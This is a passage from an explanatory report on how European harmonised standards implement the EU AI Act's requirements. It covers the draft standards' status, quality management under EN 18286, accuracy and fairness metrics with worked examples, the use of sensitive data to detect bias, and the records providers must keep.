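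The Commission says that the ruling does not apply to drafts, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited and so is not yet part of EU law. It says it must refuse access to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It applies the same reasoning to minutes, agendas and experts' contributions.

This follows the logic of the judgment, but it means free access begins when the text can no longer easily change. Outsiders can influence a draft during the public enquiry, when they can get it and comment through their national standards body, but they won't learn who proposed which clause. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who said what in unminuted discussions, and the official minutes stay on the internal platform. Confidentiality may help experts speak frankly and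 change their minds. But members of the European Parliament proposed amendments to the AI Act under their own names, and JTC 21 is now considering some of the choices they left open.

The Ombudsman noted in April that the Court of Justice took no position on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anyone the Commission refuses could ask the EU courts to decide. A practical obstacle is that the access law covers only documents an institution holds, and the Commission says it doesn't hold these.

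## What the European AI standards require

EN 18286 is the only AI standard with legal effect so far. The others are still drafts, marked by the prefix "prEN". The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, listed in its *General FAQ*, and JTC 21 is covering them mainly in eight documents.

| Number | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
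| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry opened in May |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Still a project in August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Enquiry reportedly opened in October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | Enquiry opened in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Enquiry opened in May |
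| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system | 17 | Cited in October |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

Standards bodies confirm most of these stages. The enquiry on prEN 18228 began on 7 May, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*. Finland took comments until 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), and the German comment period ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and CEN's cybersecurity draft are both dated May 2026. DIN still listed the dataset standard as a project in August.

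The evidence for the other drafts is weaker. AI Standards Hub's catalogue page, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, gives the number and title of the bias standard, but the October date comes from Napolitano's article. The number prEN 18285 comes from *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)*, published by StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts. Naderi and colleagues list prEN 18229-2 in their slides for BSI but don't give its stage.

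The scope of prEN 18229-1 is also uncertain. The title on the cover of the enquiry draft mentions only logging, but the risk-management draft of the same month cites it as "Logging, transparency and human oversight". The short title may be an abbreviation, but if JTC 21 has split up the subjects, another document will have to cover transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14).

The ten subjects do not include technical documentation, which Article 11 requires. Providers may not need a separate standard for it, because Annex IV of the Act already specifies the documentation in detail and the consultation draft of EN 18286 has a clause on product documentation. But a toy maker that wants to avoid a notified body needs standards that cover every essential requirement, including the one in Article 11.

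CEN expects to publish the risk-management standard on 30 March 2027, according to its catalogue. If the Commission then takes as long as it did with EN 18286, it could cite the standard in about June, six months before the rules for Annex III systems begin. The dataset standard is more likely to be late, since it apparently had not reached the enquiry stage by August.

The risk-management draft has a normative reference to prEN 18229-1, so providers can't fully apply it until that standard is ready. By contrast, the drafters of EN 18286 deliberately avoided normative references, which leaves providers more flexibility, according to Smith in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

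### What the drafts cover

According to CEN's project description, the dataset standard will define measures of whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. That version covered a dataset's life from planning, collection and labelling to release, maintenance and retirement. It referred readers to the bias standard for "debiasing" and to the cybersecurity standard for poisoned data, which an attacker has tampered with. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise legal phrases such as "strictly necessary", and said help would be welcome.

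*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes what the centre hoped to see in the other standards. For logging, it wanted a minimum set of items that every system records, such as times, software versions and user actions, plus rules for deciding what else to log. For human oversight, it accepted that no standard could prescribe the right measures for every system, but it wanted providers to test whether their chosen measures work, with real people where necessary. For the police's face-recognition system, that would mean checking whether officers notice wrong matches, as well as whether the screen has an override button.

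### Inside EN 18286

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, published by CEN, defines quality only as a system's fulfilment of its regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. A credit model may predict defaults accurately and satisfy the banks that buy it, but it lacks quality under the draft if its maker never examined the training data for bias.

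The provider starts by listing the AI systems that its quality management system covers and the legal requirements that apply to them. It then writes a compliance strategy, which must address the essential requirements, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. To demonstrate compliance with each essential requirement, the provider can choose a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a maker of fall detectors that develops its own solution from a detailed risk assessment.

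For now, every company that follows EN 18286 must rely on uncited standards or its own solutions for Articles 9 to 15.

Naderi and colleagues divide the rest of the standard into two layers. The organisational layer covers management's responsibilities, staff competence, planning and regular reviews. The product layer covers each AI system from first idea to retirement, with clauses on design, testing, data, suppliers, changes and incidents. A company can use the same procedures for all its systems, but it needs separate evidence for each.

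The table matches parts of Article 17(1) with clauses of the October 2025 draft, some of which have since been renumbered. The last column gives examples of what an auditor could ask a credit-scoring company to show.

| Point of Article 17(1) | Clause | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | 4.4 | A list of legal requirements for the model, with the method chosen for each |
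| (a) Managing modifications | 9.3 | The retraining plan and the approval of the latest update |
| (d) Testing and validation | 8.4 | Test plans and reports for the version on sale |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 | The origin of the loan records, and reasons for excluding any of them |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Performance figures from client banks and the company's response to them |
| (j) Communication with authorities | 7.3 | Named contacts and a log of correspondence |
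| (l) Resources and supply | 7.1, 9.2 | The contract with the credit bureau that supplies data |
| (m) Accountability | 5.3 | A document showing who can block a release |

An annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights. The draft's definition of verification also mentions consulting civil society groups and having independent experts review the risks. However, the annex is informative and the definition says only that verification "can include" these steps, so an auditor could not fail a company for leaving them out.

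BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes the published version and lists much the same topics as the draft. The standard supports compliance with Article 17, including its required procedures for monitoring and incident reporting. It does not replace the risk management system that Article 9 requires, and it contains no method for measuring a model's accuracy.

A company can build the requirements into an existing quality management system, such as one that follows ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices.

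Companies without high-risk systems may also use EN 18286, but they gain less from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of its clauses at such a company, that 37% would need reinterpretation, and that 16% would not apply.

### From Article 17 to a test record

Article 17(1)(d) requires the provider to have procedures for examining, testing and validating a high-risk system before, during and after development, and to specify how often it carries them out. The corresponding clause in the draft, 8.4, covers verification and validation. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that the system meets specified requirements. Validation also checks whether those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose.

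The draft illustrates the difference with a laboratory method. A procedure for measuring nitrogen in water may work well, but it needs separate validation before use on human blood serum. Similarly, a credit model might pass every test on credit-card customers and still be unsuitable for mortgages, because those tests provide little evidence of how people repay large loans over thirty years.

Suppose the company wants to release a new version of its mortgage model. Its written procedure requires a test before every release and another each quarter. Before testing, the risk team records the highest error rate and the largest difference between men and women that it will accept. A tester who did not build the model then runs it on past applications that the developers have not used. The manager who approves the release signs a test report that identifies the model version and the dataset and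 gives the results.

An auditor could check this chain backwards by asking a client bank which version it is running and then asking the company for that version's report. If the report is missing or is dated after the release, the company did not follow its own procedure. An earlier report that shows a failed test and a delayed release would be good evidence that the procedure works. But the audit would not establish that the company had chosen a sensible error rate.

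### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit Article 17

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 because the standard's purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and counts interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm. Severity depends partly on how many people are affected, whether they are children and whether the harm can be undone.

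The two definitions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a credit model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from a small group, such as recent immigrants. The lender loses little business and most of those rejected never complain, so the risk to its objectives is small, even though the harm to the applicants may be severe.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how AI systems may affect individuals and society, but they can then choose their controls in light of their own objectives.

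The difference in purpose is clearest in what the ISO standard omits. Naderi and colleagues found that it has no equivalent for three elements of Article 17: a strategy that includes conformity assessment, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities and notified bodies. An organisation may leave out the standard's data management controls, and the performance evaluation requirements apply to the organisation, not to each product it has sold.

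An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found that the organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk process and chosen controls for managing AI met the standard. A buyer should check which activities the certificate covers and which controls the company excluded. The certificate does not show that a particular credit model is accurate or fair, and it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

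A certified company also has less work to do for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for management, planning, staff and documents, and weakest for controls on individual products. This is their own assessment, and BSI, which sells certification, benefits if companies want both. The slides also wrongly state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. Most Annex III providers can assess themselves, and deployers don't have to arrange an assessment.

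### Process standards and thresholds

The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, sets a threshold. When a laboratory drops a helmet with a dummy head inside from a set height, the head's acceleration must not exceed 250 times that of gravity. A process standard for helmets would instead require the manufacturer to decide how much acceleration is acceptable, justify the figure, test the helmet and keep the results.

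CEN's draft standard on AI risk management is a process standard. The provider identifies the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It then reduces the risks, tests the measures and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the draft's scope, providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Annexes give guidance on setting the criteria, including for interference with fundamental rights.

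ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, is a respectable precedent for letting the manufacturer set acceptable levels. But for most devices that pose more than a low risk, a notified body reviews those levels and can refuse a certificate if the criteria are too lax. A credit-scoring company under internal control sets the criteria, runs the tests and judges the results without outside review, so the same kind of standard offers less protection.

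Much of the Act is itself procedural. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the Act's articles on high-risk systems into 87 requirements, and four people with backgrounds in AI engineering or research classified them. Most required a process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data.

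The count makes the law look more procedural than it is, because it gives every requirement equal weight. For example, the duty to put the provider's contact details in the instructions counts as much as the duty to use representative data. But the count does suggest that standards bodies did not invent the emphasis on process.

A process standard can still be demanding. If the company must choose its limit before seeing the results, explain that choice and record every failed test, it can't easily change the limit to fit the model. The record also gives an authority something specific to challenge. A fixed threshold has its own problems, since companies may do only enough to pass and the figure may soon be out of date.

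### Whether general standards can set limits

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that standards for AI in general cannot set meaningful performance thresholds, because tolerance for error depends on the use. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable when software moderates online content would be unacceptable when it helps to diagnose disease. The danger also depends on the surrounding system, such as how maintenance staff respond to warnings from software that predicts equipment failures.

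They therefore propose two layers. General standards would define types of test and the form of the evidence, and sector "profiles" would add the limits. For a general robustness test, a medical profile could set the minimum share of sick patients a system must detect and of healthy patients it must clear. A railway profile could set different limits for the same test. The JRC had also concluded that general standards may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every system, but it wanted them to ensure that providers can show their own choices are appropriate.

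The argument is a good reason not to set a single error rate for all high-risk AI, but a general standard could still include limits. Annex III of the AI Act lists particular uses, so the accuracy standard could have one annex for credit scoring and another for police face recognition, each with its own error limits.

Some limits can also be set with little knowledge of the sector because they concern the quality of the evidence. A general standard could set a minimum number of test cases for each group of people, or a maximum margin of error for the results. Bisconti and Galisai themselves suggest requiring confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a measurement is. A lender would still choose its acceptable error rate, but it could not claim to have met that rate for older applicants after testing the model on only twenty of them.

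Another option is a relative limit, under which a new system must do at least as well as the procedure it replaces. A bank could compare a new credit model with its old one on the same applications. A relative limit would work across sectors, though it would preserve any unfairness in the old procedure.

Performance limits for particular uses need to be written by people who know the sector, whether in a separate profile or an annex. Medicine is well placed because it already has practices for assessing health technology, as Bisconti and Galisai point out. Lending is harder because EU law contains no agreed figure for how far error rates may differ between groups of borrowers. A committee of lending specialists would also draw heavily on banks for its members, and consumer groups that already struggle to follow JTC 21 would have another committee to attend. Financial supervisors could balance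 the banks' influence if they took part.

None of the eight standards in the table is a sector profile. The JRC mentioned work on accuracy standards for computer vision and for language processing, but these group systems by technology rather than by sector. Unlocking a phone and searching a police database both use face recognition, yet a false match has very different consequences in each.

If the risk-management standard keeps its present form, a credit-scoring company that follows it will set its own limit on unfair rejections. Once the Commission cites the standard, an authority that thinks this limit allows too many may have to rebut a presumption of conformity without an agreed figure to compare the limit with.

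## Measuring accuracy, robustness and bias

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article does not specify any metrics, and the European standard on the subject is unfinished, so for now each provider decides what to measure and what result is good enough.

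In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of a model's answers that are correct, but the Act uses the word more broadly. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Commission's standardisation request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform its intended task, and includes a warning not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) also interprets the accuracy requirement as covering performance in general.

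Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a tester can't decide whether a system is accurate enough through technical skill alone. The tester has to choose the metrics, decide how to balance them, pick the test data and set a pass mark, and each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most. Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The paper analyses these choices but does not measure how providers make them, so it can't show how often providers choose badly.

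### The missing benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an agreed scoring method, used to compare systems. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes, which maintain measurement standards. This duty is weak because the Commission does not have to produce anything itself.

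Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks, and no official one appears to have been published since for any high-risk use. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has concentrated on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and this work gives makers of credit-scoring models no test to run. The Centre coordinated a pool of experts who worked out how to identify general-purpose models and when they might pose systemic risks (Joint Research Centre, 2025). It also published an external study on safety benchmarks for these models, Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025).

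The metrology institutes are still working out what research they need. EURAMET, their European association, announced a workshop on these needs in *Building Trustworthy AI for European Science*, with commonly agreed metrics as one of its aims. The European Commission has promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but its May 2026 draft covers only classification.

An official benchmark would be easier to create for some uses than for others. Face-recognition suppliers could all test their systems on the same collection of photographs. A shared test for credit models would be harder to create because loan records are confidential. Lending also differs between countries, so a single European test might not suit any country well.

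### Choosing a metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with an app whose maker claimed it detected melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that software could score about as well across the whole population by classifying everyone as healthy.

Testers therefore usually report at least two figures. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases the system finds. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose the tumour-detection device's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and a hospital uses it to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom have a tumour.

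| | Device raises an alarm | Device raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No tumour | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, so the device's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 16%. Precision is low because healthy people far outnumber people with tumours, and even a 5% error rate among them produces far more alarms than the tumours do. If half the scans in the developer's test set had shown tumours, the same device's precision would have been 95%. A buyer who sees only that figure will badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

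The device is also right in 95% of all cases. Software that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%, but it would miss every tumour, including the 95 that the device finds.

Which metric matters most depends on the harm each error causes. In cancer screening, a false alarm leads to anxiety and another scan, while a missed tumour can be fatal. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives two contrasting examples. A video filter for children should have high precision in what it lets through, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop may accept false alerts from shoplifting detection software if the software catches most shoplifters. Customers whom security guards wrongly stop might weigh the errors differently, but they have no say in the choice of metric.

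Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)). A tumour-detection model with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses 40% of tumours and the second misses 10%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting each metric separately. Annex IV of the Act requires providers to justify their metrics and to report accuracy for particular groups, but it does not explicitly require them to report the metrics behind a combined score separately.

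A developer can also weight each type of error, for example by counting a missed melanoma as fifty false alarms. This at least puts the judgement in writing, so an assessor can challenge it. But it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the cost of extra appointments, which some ethicists dispute.

### Test data and statistical uncertainty

A test uses only a sample of the cases a system will handle, and another sample would give a slightly different result. Suppose a credit model predicts loan repayment correctly for 950 of 1,000 past borrowers. Its observed accuracy is 95%, but its true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower.

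A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The Wilson interval is a standard method for proportions. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of cases and *z* as 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

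If a model is right about 950 of 1,000 borrowers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 93.5% to 96.2%. If 100 of those borrowers are over seventy and the model is right about 95 of them, the interval for that group is about 88.8% to 97.8%. The observed accuracy is 95% in both cases, but the error rate among older borrowers could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

The problem is worse for smaller groups. If a tenth of those older borrowers belong to an ethnic minority, the test contains only ten such people, and its results would almost never reveal a moderate problem. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that doing this for several characteristics at once requires a very large dataset. Developers who instead match each characteristic separately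 may have the right shares of women and of black patients but still have too few black women.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will process in use. Ten photographs of one patient's skin carry less information than photographs of ten patients, and a bank that tests its system on a thousand borrowers from one wealthy city learns little about how well it works for customers elsewhere, however narrow the interval.

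### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the provider requires the credit model to be at least 94% accurate. The observed accuracy of 95% meets this requirement, but the lower end of the interval is 93.5%, so the test has not ruled out that the model's true accuracy is below 94%.

Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above the pass mark gives the provider a reason to collect more test cases. It also prevents a weak model from passing through luck on a small sample. But if the rule applied to every subgroup, many good models would fail, because a model would need about 99 correct answers in a group of 100 to pass. An assessor could reasonably apply the rule to the whole test and require more data on any group whose interval is too wide to be useful.

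The pass mark is harder to justify. The provider can compare the system with the people who do the job now, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the average person doing the job or the best. The pass mark also depends on the system's role. They argue that melanoma software should do better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly examination of high-risk patients, but that a lower level may be enough if it only supports family doctors who refer suspicious moles. When a system performs a new task, the provider has no existing procedure to compare it with and must argue directly about how much harm is tolerable.

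### Robustness

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions change. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks that the European standards bodies have adopted, describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no test could establish. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness means little until the provider specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

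For the tumour-detection device, the claim might be that sensitivity stays above 93% when a hospital uses a different make of scanner or a lower radiation dose. The tester measures sensitivity under standard conditions, repeats the test under each changed condition and compares the drop with a tolerance set in advance.

Some changes to a system's input arise naturally, such as poor lighting in the footage that police search with face recognition. Others are deliberate, such as a pattern on someone's glasses that makes the software mistake them for another person. A system can cope well with natural changes and fail completely against deliberate ones, so a general robustness score would be misleading. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. Tamponi and colleagues cite research on batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

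Like Bisconti and Galisai, they want sector standards to supplement the general ones, in this case by listing the disturbances to test. They also propose a shared repository of benchmarks and test methods, to which providers could suggest additions. This could keep up with new attacks better than a standard that takes years to revise. It would need an independent editor, because companies will tend to suggest tests that their own products pass.

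### Two measures of fairness

Testers can define fairness in many ways. Demographic parity requires a model to approve the same share of loan applicants from each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among applicants who would repay. New York's bias audits compare selection rates, so they measure something close to demographic parity.

The example below assumes two groups that repay at different rates. In both groups, the credit model approves 90% of reliable borrowers and 10% of unreliable ones.

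| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Reliable borrowers approved | 720 | 540 |
| Other applicants approved | 20 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 74% | 58% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, since a reliable borrower has the same chance in either group. It fails demographic parity by 16 percentage points.

To equalise the approval rates, the bank could approve 160 more people from group B. Only 60 reliable borrowers in that group still lack a loan, so at least 100 of the new loans would go to people who will default. If the bank found all 60, it would approve every reliable borrower in group B but only 90% of those in group A, which would violate equal opportunity. Alternatively, the bank could approve 160 fewer people from group A. It would then approve at most 580 of that group's 800 reliable borrowers, or 72.5%, which would also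 violate equal opportunity.

If both groups repaid at the same rate, this model would satisfy both measures. When repayment rates differ, the choice between the measures depends partly on why. A lender can fairly say that it did not cause the difference and that loans people can't repay also hurt the borrowers. But if past discrimination explains why group B earns less, a model that satisfies equal opportunity will still pass on some of the effects of that discrimination.

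Equal opportunity is also harder to measure than demographic parity, which requires only a record of decisions and of who belongs to which group. A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It can estimate this from similar borrowers, or lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject and accept the losses.

The AI Act does not specify which of these measures to use, and the European standard on bias is still a draft. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) warns that benchmarks for fairness and bias may give a false sense of certainty, because there is no clear and stable right answer to compare results with. A provider that reports only the measure its model passes could therefore look fair even though every number it reports is accurate. An assessor should ask for the underlying figures, as in the table above, because the other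 measures can be calculated from them.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Both measures require the tester to know which group each person belongs to. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a bank can compare its results for men and women under the ordinary rules. It needs a specific legal basis to compare results for ethnic groups.

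Article 10(5) of the original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union deleted that paragraph and moved the legal basis to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. The article permits these additional providers and deployers to process such data but does not require them to look for bias.

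Any use of the data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect security and privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
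- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

When a software firm sells a credit model to a bank, the bank may hold data on its customers' ethnicity that the firm needs for a test. On a plain reading, the ban on sharing prevents the bank from sending the data, but since the 2026 change the bank can run the test itself and give the firm the aggregate results. Article 4a makes no express exception for notified bodies, but they can presumably still examine the data, because Annex VII gives them access to test data.

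Deleting the data can cause a problem for a model that the bank retrains every quarter, because bias can return after any update and the bank may no longer have the data needed to detect it. The bank could argue that correction is a continuing process, or it could collect the data again.

A bank with a legal basis may also lack the data it needs to test for ethnic bias. Many lenders have never asked about ethnicity, and some applicants would refuse to answer or suspect the bank's motives. Guessing ethnicity from names or addresses introduces errors into the test. Still, a bank that wants to check for ethnic bias before the high-risk rules apply now has a clearer legal basis for doing so. The preamble states that this basis should be available early for that purpose.

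### From test scores to everyday use

The Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies and found that many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. Even a well-designed test can poorly predict how a system will perform in use.

Test scores can be misleading when test data leak into training. Language models learn from internet text that may include published test questions and their answers, so a high score may reflect memorised answers. Leaks also occur in simpler systems, for example when scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing such data by patient instead of by image. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same test causes a subtler leak, because the test gradually becomes part of the training.

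A company that builds on another firm's model may be unable to check whether its test data was in the model's training data. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment software that uses an outside language model to read CVs and score applicants. They stress in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the software's provider is responsible for compliance but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, requires a written agreement between the two that covers information and technical access, but a small software firm may have little power to negotiate one with a large AI company. The firm can partly protect itself by testing with new, unpublished CVs.

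Conditions also change after the test. A credit model trained on data from years of low interest rates may assess borrowers less accurately once rates rise, even though its code and original test score are the same. Bisconti and Galisai note that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

A system may give different answers to the same input. Language models often choose their words partly at random. A developer can suppress this in a laboratory by fixing the starting point of the random process and the versions of the hardware and software, but this is harder in a live service, which runs on many machines and receives frequent updates. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that testers stop expecting identical outputs and check whether measured properties, such as error rate, stay stable when conditions vary within set limits. Laboratories would report how much their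 results varied between runs.

A system's average accuracy can stay the same while its decisions about individuals change. Recruitment software might be right about 90% of applicants in every run but reject different people each time. Similarly, two credit models might each be right about 950 of the same 1,000 applicants. If their errors don't overlap, the models disagree about 100 people, whose loans depend on which model the bank chose. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes it as a way to measure performance for individuals. A provider could report how many decisions change between runs or between equally accurate models, and send those cases to a human.

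### Which requirements an assessor can test

The 2025 mapping by Buscemi and colleagues lists 66 checks under 48 sub-requirements. Only 13 test how a system behaves, and the other 53 are controls on procedures and safeguards.

| Requirement | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 5 | 2 |
| Transparency | 2 | 6 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 8 |
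| Risk management | 1 | 8 |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 4 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 |
| Accountability | 0 | 5 |
| Quality management | 0 | 4 |
| Record-keeping | 0 | 4 |

In some rows, the lack of tests does no harm. For example, an assessor can confirm that a system keeps logs by looking at the logs, and measuring them would add little.

Under robustness, the mapping's only check on accuracy concerns calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated credit model gives a group of borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 10% of them default. But a model could be calibrated by giving every borrower the average risk, which would be useless for deciding who gets a loan. A separate check under technical documentation covers performance evidence in general, and the mapping calls for fairness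 metrics across protected groups, but neither specifies which metrics to use.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. They checked the data for bias by checking that the different attacks were evenly represented. That makes sense for this software, but the case study did not test the mapping on discrimination between people.

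Human oversight is hard to measure because it depends on the people as well as the software. A radiologist may catch the device's mistakes on a quiet morning and miss them at the end of a night shift. The results of a trial with deliberate errors, like the one suggested earlier for stadium guards, would apply only to the staff and workload of the hospital that ran it, and the provider must design the oversight before it knows what those will be. Transparency tests can show that a system produces explanations, but checking whether the explanations accurately reflect how the system reached its output requires separate methods.

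Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which is even harder to test. A tester can establish that a credit model wrongly rejects 10% of reliable borrowers, but not whether that rate is acceptable.

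## Technical documentation, logs and instructions for use

A test result is of little use to an assessor unless the provider recorded the system version, test data and method. The AI Act requires five main records, which have different readers.

| Record | Main readers | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Market surveillance authorities, and the notified body if there is one | Ten years |
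| Logs (Article 12) | Deployers, the provider and investigators | Six months |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployers | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Authorities and buyers | Ten years |
| Database entry (Article 49) | The public, with exceptions | No set period, but the provider must keep it up to date |

The ten-year retention period starts when the system goes on the market or into service. On a literal reading, the maker of a mortgage model could destroy the file after ten years even if a bank still uses the model. A bank that builds its own model must keep the file with the records that financial law requires. Member states decide how files remain available when a provider goes bankrupt. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) gives the example of a start-up that deposits the access details for its backups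 with a notary for ten years.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain these records. Since July 2026, under an amendment to the Act, they request the records from the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for any it does not have. According to the amendment's preamble, these bodies keep any power they already had to ask a company directly. The Act does not give a rejected loan applicant the right to see the technical file.

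### Logs

The automatic logs that Article 12 requires should let people detect risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the provider decides what to record. A useful log entry for the credit-scoring model would contain the time, the applicant's data, the model version, the score and whether a loan officer overrode it. An investigator could then run the same data through the same version and check the score.

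The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. This should be enough to reconstruct how a wrong match led to an arrest. But the police need not log inputs that produced no match, so the logs may contain nothing about suspects the system missed. The list also omits the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system treats two faces as the same person. Bisconti and Galisai want logs to include it, with good reason, since lowering the threshold produces more false matches. They also want standards to require logs that nobody can alter without being detected.

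Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs with their other financial records. Six months is short for a job applicant who needs time to find out that others had the same experience. Keeping logs longer would help such people but would also mean storing more personal data about everyone else.

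### Instructions for use

Instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups, input data, human oversight, maintenance and how to interpret the outputs and logs. AESIA points out that the deployer is an organisation, so the instructions have to serve everyone from the manager responsible for the system to the person who uses it. At a bank, for example, managers need to know for which customers the credit model is unreliable, and a loan officer needs to know what a score of 620 means and when to override it.

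Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so a provider can use the instructions to pass its own work on to them, for example by telling banks to check every score for bias. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts reviewed technical documentation written by a language model and repeatedly faulted it for leaving continuous monitoring to the user. The experts did not examine any real company's files, so their comments illustrate possible faults but not how common they are.

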